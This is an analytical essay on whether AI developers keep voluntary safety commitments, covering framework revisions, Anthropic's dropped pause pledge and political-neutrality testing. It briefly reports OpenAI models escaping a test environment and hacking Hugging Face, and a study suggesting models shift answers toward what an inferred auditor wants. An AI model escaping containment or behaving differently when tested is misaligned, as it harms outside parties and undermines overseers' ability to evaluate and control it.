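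xAI's draft had also contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking when xAI released it in July 2025, and the final framework, published in August, no longer had them. xAI had called the earlier document a draft, so it was free to change it. The timing still looks bad. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's test results, despite having promised to share such results.

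The dispute about Google is less clear-cut. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and this update appears to meet that standard. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run more safety tests and that these supported releasing Deep Think.

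The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, Google's first answer was misleading. But Google may still have kept the promise in its framework. Outsiders can't tell whether it did the tests, and Stelling and colleagues found that the framework did not commit it to publishing evaluation results.

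OpenAI had a similar argument over wording that month. It rated a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" for hacking ability. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It then argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test that ability. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined the text and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous.

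In each of these disputes, the developer interpreted its own rule and chose the reading that let it release the model. Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the question before the release. That may soon change in the United States. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has given developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

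### Promises that depend on competitors

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised that year, lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible.

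By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. (Anthropic had made the strongest of these pledges, so its retreat has attracted the most argument.)

There is a reasonable case for such conditions, because if a dangerous capability is already widely available, a developer that shows restraint may lose a lot of business and prevent very little harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Google, makes a similar argument. But such conditions make each developer's standards depend on everybody else's, so if one lowers its safeguards, the others can follow without breaking a promise.

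Stelling and colleagues also found changes unrelated to competitors. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils involved in safety decisions, and the new one mentions only an "appropriate governance function". xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Without explanations for these edits, outsiders can't tell whether a developer found a rule impractical or just wanted fewer obligations.

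### Promises kept at a cost

The best example from a developer other than Anthropic is OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It was still holding back its largest planned run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

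OpenAI also linked the new safeguards to a separate finding. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath* (2026) says Astra had already reached it. OpenAI had promised to halt development at this threshold until its safeguards were good enough.

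Delaying a major training run while competitors carry on is expensive, and a blanket skeptic would have predicted that OpenAI would find a reason not to delay. But OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, so OpenAI had strong reasons to slow down even without a promise. It was also planning to rewrite the framework. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public, so whether it kept the promise depends on whether its safeguards met the "Critical" standard by then, and on which version of the standard is applied.

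According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The institute's reviewers also criticized Anthropic for other military work.

Developers have also kept some less demanding promises. Twelve developers published safety frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US government's AI safety institute access to their models for testing. Developers have probably kept more promises than anyone has recorded, because running promised tests rarely makes the news. A list of famous cases will therefore make developers look less reliable than they are. Undetected breaches make them look more reliable, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

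### Is distrust justified, and should it be equal?

Some distrust is justified on average. If all you know is that a technology company made a voluntary promise about AI safety, the White House study suggests starting with roughly even odds of finding evidence that it kept the promise. The odds should be lower for a promise that is expensive to keep and hard to check, such as OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, and lower still for promises to stop and wait, because four leading developers have weakened theirs. The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

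Treating all developers alike is still a mistake, though how big a mistake depends on which ones you compare. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have consistently scored far above xAI and DeepSeek. The differences seem to extend beyond paperwork. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave when they act as autonomous agents. These results don't measure whether developers kept their promises, but they are harder to improve by writing a better policy document.

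The scorecards give much less reason to treat the leading developers differently from one another. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in the White House study comes from one question out of 30. You also couldn't have predicted from the scores that OpenAI would give its Superalignment team far too few chips, or that it would later pause training.

It may be more useful to distinguish between promises than between companies. Calculations from Wang and colleagues' published results show that differences between companies account for about 14 percent of the variation in their yes-or-no answers, while differences between promises account for about 36 percent. Part of that gap arises because some promises are easier to document than others. Still, an observer who trusted all sixteen companies equally, but doubted promises about securing model weights much more than promises about watermarking, would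 have predicted the answers better than one who knew only the companies' overall scores.

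## What happened when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment?

Anthropic's pause promise is probably the best-documented case of a developer giving up a demanding safety commitment. The company has published every version of its policy. Holden Karnofsky has explained at length why he wanted to change it, and people who had counted on the promise argued with him publicly. So we can check whether skepticism influenced the decision.

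### The 2023 promise

The RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In 2023 Anthropic rated its own models ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but weren't reliable enough to be much help with something like a biological weapon. A model that made a catastrophe substantially more likely would need ASL-3 safeguards, such as security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to get past.

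In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever a model's capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. It would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and it aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail them if a sixfold increase could make it dangerous. Because this margin was wider than the gap between tests, Anthropic should be able to notice a problem before the model became dangerous. If a model failed and the safeguards weren't ready, training would stop. If the model had already reached the next level of danger, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

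The company also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it ruled out an excuse that several developers have since adopted, saying that a competitor's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one too. The main exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

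When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause" training if safety work fell behind. It told the British government the same thing in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. But it also called the commitments its "current best guess" and warned that it would need to revise them quickly. The board would have to approve any change, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Anthropic also said that most updates would be incremental, so a careful reader at the time would have expected the details to change but had little reason to expect the pause to disappear.

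### A wider escape clause

In the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it widened the exception. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor could trigger this exception, whereas the earlier one concerned rogue states.

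The third version, in 2026, went further by changing what Anthropic would do by default:

| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the stronger safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | In an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | If a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | By default, unless Anthropic had a clear lead or its close competitors all had strong safeguards |

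Anthropic had already loosened smaller promises. In 2024 it extended the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and it dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could measure it with confidence. It also admitted that it had sometimes fallen short of the old rules. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders could hardly have discovered them, so the company deserves some credit for disclosing them.

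A change in March 2025 is harder to excuse. Anthropic had originally promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic gave this up because dangerous abilities don't come neatly grouped into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The reason may be good, but Anthropic dropped the promise only two months before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, when it would have had to keep it.

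### Version 3.0

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching a more demanding threshold. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. It conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. If a model had crossed this threshold, the existing policy would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims.

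Two weeks later Anthropic published version 3.0 without the general promise to pause. The new version set a much higher threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Security strong enough to keep out hostile governments became a recommendation for the whole industry instead of an obligation for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company will try to advance these industry recommendations but can't commit to following them alone. Anthropic kept an unconditional promise to maintain its existing ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological weapons.

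Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the new research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor close to having one can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong case. Neither condition applies if even one careless competitor is close to having such a model, which is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about.

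In exchange, the company promised to disclose more. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses how dangerous its models are and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The reports also cover models that only its own staff use, if these pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. Anthropic promises to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, and grades its own progress on them. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments.

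By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals, by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on its data retention policies. Those goals were fairly easy to meet, so meeting them is little evidence of how Anthropic would behave if a promise became hard to keep.

Later revisions strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate, and by July it said it "would strongly consider" doing so in cases the policy didn't cover. Any developer could say that, whether or not it meant it. A more useful change gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But in July Anthropic stopped promising to show the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and instead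 promised to show them to at least 200 employees. It said that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That may well be true, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

Anthropic has also shown restraint that the policy didn't clearly require. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, although version 3.0 set no threshold for hacking. As we saw earlier, people disagree about how much that decision cost the company.

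### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and began pushing for what became version 3.0 the following month. He says he wanted the policies to speed up developers' safety work, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks, and that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of the main goals.

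His best-known reason for dropping the pause commitment is that competitors wouldn't match it. He thinks some companies not far behind Anthropic would see a pause as an opportunity. He also expects that pausing to raise the alarm would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" in the current political climate and would probably help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

Some of the safeguards were also not achievable in time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years they would have models whose weights they were supposed to protect from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something similarly drastic. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026) cites a report from the research institute RAND that describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

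This is a good reason to think that keeping the promise would have been extremely expensive, but not that it would have been impossible. Anthropic had promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, so the promise was meant for exactly this situation. To justify dropping it, Anthropic also needs the claim that the world would be no safer, or even less safe, if it fell behind its competitors.

Karnofsky's third reason is that a pause commitment discourages honest assessment. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could mean stopping for years, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. He thinks that under the old policy Anthropic would constantly have had to argue either that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards were good enough.

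Such arguments are easy to make because the tests don't settle how high the risk is. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But it can't show that the risk is high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

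A strict promise with a harsh consequence can make a developer's safety assessments less truthful, and critics who want stricter promises should take that seriously. Anthropic could have addressed this problem without removing the consequence, by keeping the pause commitment and letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says there are no well-established organizations for reviewing its risk assessments, while Williams and Freund reply that the company could do more to help create them.

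### What the old policy changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky also says the old RSP changed what Anthropic did. His clearest example is protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a chatbot to give help it's supposed to refuse. Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for signs of weapons work. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized this largely because of pressure from the RSP.

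Besides building the classifiers, engineers had to make them run efficiently on every relevant conversation. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partner companies that sold access to Claude had to run the same checks. Karnofsky thinks that without the RSP, only some teams would have made this work a priority, and the protection would have been weak. He isn't sure the effort was worth it.

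His view of the RSP's effect on security is more mixed. He thinks it was good that the RSP led Anthropic to build up its security work. But it also concentrated effort on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. He isn't convinced these measures were the best use of people's time, and he says there was confusion about what the ASL-3 standard required.

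In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which also affected internal discussions. Since then, when colleagues have considered changing a safeguard, Karnofsky has often heard someone point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

This account comes from Karnofsky, who was responsible for much of the work, and outsiders can't check most of it. But he includes failures and doubts, which makes the successes more believable. If he's right, a promise can work partly because a company's own staff take it seriously, even when the public doesn't. In the payoff condition, this is part of S, the reasons for keeping a promise that don't depend on outsiders' belief. The public still matters somewhat, because Karnofsky's original idea was partly that a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had set publicly.

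He concludes that promises should be ambitious but achievable. He would also like people to judge a revision on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad in itself.

That presumption does discourage developers from promising things they aren't sure about. But without it a promise does very little. If a developer can loosen its rules whenever it has good reasons, and it also judges the reasons, then outsiders know only that it will do what seems best to it at the time. They knew that before it promised anything. It seems sensible to presume more strongly against a change that benefits the developer, or that comes shortly before the old rule would have been expensive. Version 3.0 fits both descriptions. (Karnofsky has an interest in the matter himself, since he works for Anthropic and is married to one of its founders.)

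### Was it ever a commitment?

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers argue, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He had been asking about an earlier, vaguer assurance that Anthropic wouldn't advance the state of the art in AI. He says they contrasted that assurance with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold them to. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he found consistent.

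Habryka's main objection is about what counts as a commitment. If Anthropic's leaders were always going to rewrite the policy if they came to think a pause was unwise, then a pause required both a dangerous model without safeguards and leaders who wanted to pause. He thinks the company should have called the RSP an internal document published for transparency and made clear that it promised nothing about the future.

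Karnofsky replies that it took about a year of hard work to change the policy, so it's wrong to say that Anthropic could revise it at any time. He is also surprised that so few critics have specified who promised what, and who made important plans because of it. Critics have quoted an earlier defense of the RSP by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Hubinger says he claimed only that the text made clear when Anthropic would pause, not that the text would never change.

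Habryka relies largely on his memories of private conversations, but his account fits the public record. Anthropic wrote in the first version of its policy that it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". Williams and Freund, who are much more sympathetic to the company, also say it gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct this. It's less clear how many people acted on that impression. One critic says people chose careers because of it but doesn't name anyone who did.

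The writer Zvi Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep the promise, which he thinks is much better than breaking it quietly later or rewriting it on the eve of a release. He doesn't want Anthropic to pause when pausing makes no sense, just because it once said it would. But he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another, and should face consequences even if the decision was right. He suggests that from now on Anthropic say it is "intending" to do things rather than "committed" to them.

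Mowshowitz now expects Anthropic to release its models unless the danger is obvious and extreme. But he promises to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for a long time at a significant cost. He has lost a great deal of trust in Anthropic without becoming a blanket skeptic, and Anthropic knows what it would have to do to change his mind.

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release dangerous models. They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and disclose more, which they think was the best option.

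They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither promise would have cost much or depended on competitors, so Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause commitment don't explain why it offered so few firm promises in its place.

### Punishment from someone who never believed

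Williams and Freund also say they worry less than other critics because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Their reaction is a small example of what the argument about blanket skepticism predicts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, is a more extreme case. In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, a reader quotes him as saying that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. He asks people to notice that he was right to call it empty. The reader searched for an earlier written statement of this view and couldn't find one. Habryka answered that Yudkowsky had made such predictions in a 2024 conversation, in front of thirty or more people. That is decent evidence that Yudkowsky disbelieved the policy at the time, although nobody in the discussion produced his exact words.

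A developer that goes back on a promise can lose only the trust it had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one observer thought there was a 60 percent chance Anthropic would pause when its policy required it, and now thinks there is a 10 percent chance. Another observer's estimate fell from 2 percent to 1. If everybody had been like the second observer, Anthropic could have dropped the promise and lost almost no trust.

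Yudkowsky can still persuade people who believed the promise to trust Anthropic less, as he tried to do here. He can also campaign for laws and treaties, which don't depend on trust in developers. His remark may even have hurt Anthropic more because he could say he had seen it coming. But the remark can only do that through its effect on other people, and it works best if some of them still trusted the company.

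Someone who doesn't believe a promise when it is made might still give the developer full credit for keeping it. Yudkowsky asks people to judge his cynicism by how things end up, not by promises or early signs of hope. By that standard, a long and costly pause would count in Anthropic's favor. An observer who follows this rule gives a developer no reason to make promises, but a good reason to behave well. Only a skeptic who would also dismiss the pause, perhaps as a publicity stunt, gives the developer no reason to do either.

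### Did disbelief contribute to the decision?

Anthropic says it dropped the commitment because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky mentions outsiders' refusal to believe the company's promises as a reason. A company might not admit to such a motive, so the omission doesn't rule it out.

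The timing also suggests that disbelief did not lead Anthropic to drop the commitment. Many of those who complained in 2026 did so because they had believed the promise, and their trust fell after Anthropic withdrew it. For blanket skepticism to have weakened the incentive to keep the promise, the distrust would have had to come before the withdrawal.

Competition and the losses from pausing seem enough to explain the decision. Anthropic would have lost its place among the leading developers during a pause that might last years. Even an audience that could perfectly tell kept promises from broken ones would probably not have rewarded Anthropic enough to make up for that loss.

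Legal risk probably wasn't a major reason for rewriting the RSP. California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which could discourage companies from making strong promises in them, but Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document.

Skepticism about Anthropic's judgment may also have contributed. Karnofsky says a pause would make Anthropic look deluded, meaning that people wouldn't treat it as evidence of danger. Williams and Freund disagree, and think a pause would have been a credible signal that might have led others to act. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic had less to gain from pausing because people doubted its warnings. This differs from blanket skepticism, which is doubt about the company's word, because someone could be certain that Anthropic would pause as promised and still think the danger was imaginary.

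Some critics respond that Anthropic should have tried harder to change the political climate before giving up on it. They say Anthropic could have announced that its models were approaching the thresholds, that nobody could reliably tell whether they were dangerous, and that it needed either regulation or an agreement among developers. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

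People's belief in the promise may also have affected how Anthropic withdrew it. If nobody had taken the promise seriously, the company could have left it in the policy and ignored it when a pause was required. Because people were watching, ignoring it would have caused a scandal, so Anthropic had good reason to change the policy openly and in advance. That gave outsiders a chance to object and to stop relying on the promise.

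### Did the reaction make developers warier of promising?

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without disclosing more in return. Several large developers have weakened theirs, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already begun in 2025 to make their safeguards depend on what competitors do, so the criticism of Anthropic in 2026 can't have caused that. The criticism may have discouraged developers from making promises since then, but they could also have learned from Anthropic that a company can drop a major promise and survive. Either effect would lead to weaker policies, so we can't tell from the policies which one occurred.

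There is better evidence about Anthropic itself. Karnofsky says that after seeing the effects of an overly rigid RSP, he generally wants fewer commitments and more flexibility. Anthropic has promised outside reviews of its Risk Reports only for extremely capable models, although it hopes to start much sooner. One reason Karnofsky gives for this is that the company is less likely to regret a late commitment.

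He has written a private document about when he thinks Anthropic should pause on its own. He may publish a version of it, but he doesn't want to make it a commitment because he has very little confidence that he could define the right circumstances in advance.

Disbelief doesn't seem to be the cause of this silence. In the earlier example, the developer gained by announcing its promise to a discerning audience because it had only a 20 percent chance of falling short. If that chance is 50 percent and the other numbers stay the same, it expects 40 in credit and 75 in penalties, so it will keep quiet even though this audience is willing to believe it.

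A more trusting audience wouldn't solve this, because even if it always gave credit, the developer would expect only 50. A smaller penalty would help, and Karnofsky is in effect asking for one when he says that people shouldn't presume loosening to be bad. But it would also make the promise easier to abandon. The developer could instead promise something it's more confident of keeping. Anthropic has more or less done this with version 3.0. It is much more likely to keep its new promises, but they would restrain it much less if its models became dangerous.

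## Do promises of political neutrality earn any trust?

A promise of political neutrality applies every time somebody asks a chatbot about abortion or taxes, whereas Anthropic could have gone years without having to act on its pause promise. Users therefore get plenty of chances to see whether a developer is keeping its promise of neutrality, but they may think a chatbot is biased because it doesn't share their opinions.

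### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will be objective by default, although users can ask it for something else. To test this, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. Those on immigration include a complaint about "racist border militarization" and a question about why the military isn't stopping an invasion.

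A version of GPT-5 then scores the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). An answer loses marks if it:

- dismisses the user's viewpoint
- amplifies the user's political stance
- presents a political opinion as the chatbot's own
- covers one side when several are legitimate
- refuses to discuss politics without a good reason.

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 for bias, and OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 percent. The bias appeared mostly in answers to emotionally charged questions, and liberal ones had the largest effect.

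OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any sign of political bias. Few of those answers have anything to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If, hypothetically, 1 answer in 100 were political, up to 1 percent of the political answers could be biased.

Anthropic tests models with pairs of requests from opposing perspectives, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

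In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's two Claude models scored 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic ran the Claude models with their usual background instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference, so they may explain part of the gap between Claude and GPT-5.

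Both developers wrote their own tests and used their own models as graders. Anthropic did more to let others check the result, publishing its questions and grading instructions and having GPT-5 regrade some of the answers. Anthropic's grader and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent agreement among human graders doing a similar task.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95 and 96 percent for two newer models. The company also said it was working with three outside organizations to review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeats the promise of neutrality and calls the company a leader in evaluating political bias, but gives no new scores.

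### Why the results are hard to interpret

Most people would agree on what counts as a failure of a developer's weapons safeguards, such as a chatbot helping someone make nerve gas. They agree much less about which political answers count as failures. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political neutrality isn't well defined, so political bias can't be either.

Whether a polite evasion counts as neutral depends on what you think neutrality is for, and Anthropic's two graders disagreed on some of these cases. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

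Different tests can also give the same developer very different results. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Five were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender, although Grok 4 had come second in Anthropic's test a year earlier.

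GPT looked much less neutral in a study by Convovo, a design studio led by a Cornell professor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), the researchers asked GPT and Grok whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. GPT picked the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers, and Grok picked the Republican in 92 percent.

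These studies don't contradict one another, because they used different versions of the models in different countries and measured different things. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the same party whenever a user forces it to choose.

People can reasonably read OpenAI's promise in different ways and disagree about whether the company broke it. OpenAI objects that Convovo used an interface for software developers and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. It could add that it promised objectivity by default, and Convovo's question demanded a side. A Republican might reply that a model that recommends the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts obviously has a preference.

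The models may also adapt to whoever seems to be testing them. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), researchers gave six models partisan survey questions and asked who was probably asking. In 94 percent of the descriptions, the model named a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, usually because the question was multiple choice. The paper argues that models expect this person to want a left-leaning answer. If so, a multiple-choice quiz could make a model look more liberal than it is with ordinary users. (OpenAI and Anthropic use open-ended requests, which at least remove that clue.)

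### The hostile media effect

Even if people agreed on a definition of neutrality, they might not recognize a neutral answer. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Lebanon. The students rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favor). Pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought the news favored the other side. Students with neutral or mixed views gave it 3.8.

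Vallone and colleagues offer two explanations. Partisans may believe most of the good evidence supports them, so coverage that treats both sides equally seems too kind to their opponents. The two sides may also notice or remember different things. Pro-Israeli students estimated that 57 percent of the references to Israel were unfavorable, while pro-Arab students estimated 26 percent. In both groups, students who said they knew more about the massacre saw more bias.

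If people react to chatbots in the same way, neutrality is bad for business. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are liberal and half are conservative, and they all think an answer is fair only if it takes their side. A chatbot that always sides with liberals satisfies half of its users, while a neutral one satisfies nobody. In the payoff condition, the audience's discernment is negative, because users give the developer more credit for breaking its promise of neutrality than for keeping it. Even if half of the users accepted neutral answers, the developer would earn no more from neutrality than from pleasing one side.

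But the effect isn't universal. Vallone and colleagues also telephoned 160 voters three days before the 1980 presidential election, and 66 percent thought the media had generally been fair. Those who did see bias nearly always thought it hurt their own candidate. When the researchers later showed particular articles to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, they found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these people had strong feelings about either candidate. We should therefore expect the effect mainly among people who care a great deal about an issue.

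### Do users reward neutral answers?

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall conducted the largest study of how people perceive chatbots' politics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, comparing answers from 24 models on 30 political topics without knowing which model had written which answer.

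Democrats and Republicans both thought that nearly all the AI models leaned left, so Democrats were willing to acknowledge bias in their own favor. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw it in those of seven. Republicans thought the slant was stronger.

People thought OpenAI's models leaned left the most, about four times as much as Google's, which they couldn't reliably tell from neutral. xAI's models came second, even though xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased output.

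The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. People saw less bias in the new answers, and the improvement was largest among Republicans. People also rated the answers as better, trusted them more, and said they were more likely to consider using the model. Since adding an instruction takes a developer almost no effort, even a small gain in trust could make neutrality worthwhile.

The neutral answers contained more words like "balance" and "complex", so people may partly have been rewarding a careful tone. Hall concedes that an answer can seem neutral without being correct, and vice versa. A developer that trained its models only to seem neutral might teach them to hedge about plain facts.

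The models' original answers may really have been slanted, so this isn't a clean test of how partisans react to a neutral answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans for their own positions on issues such as gun control and the death penalty, and had them rate answers without knowing the source. Some answers argued for one side, some gave each side a short paragraph of equal length, and others were the default answers of five models. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, for people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue.

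| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People slightly preferred answers that agreed with them to balanced ones, but they liked balanced answers far more than answers from the other side. With an evenly split audience, a one-sided chatbot would get an average approval of 0.61 and a balanced one just under 0.69. A developer seeking the highest average approval would do better by taking a side only if more than about 78 percent of its users were on that side. A chatbot marketed to conservatives might have such an audience, but ChatGPT, with more than a billion users, presumably doesn't.

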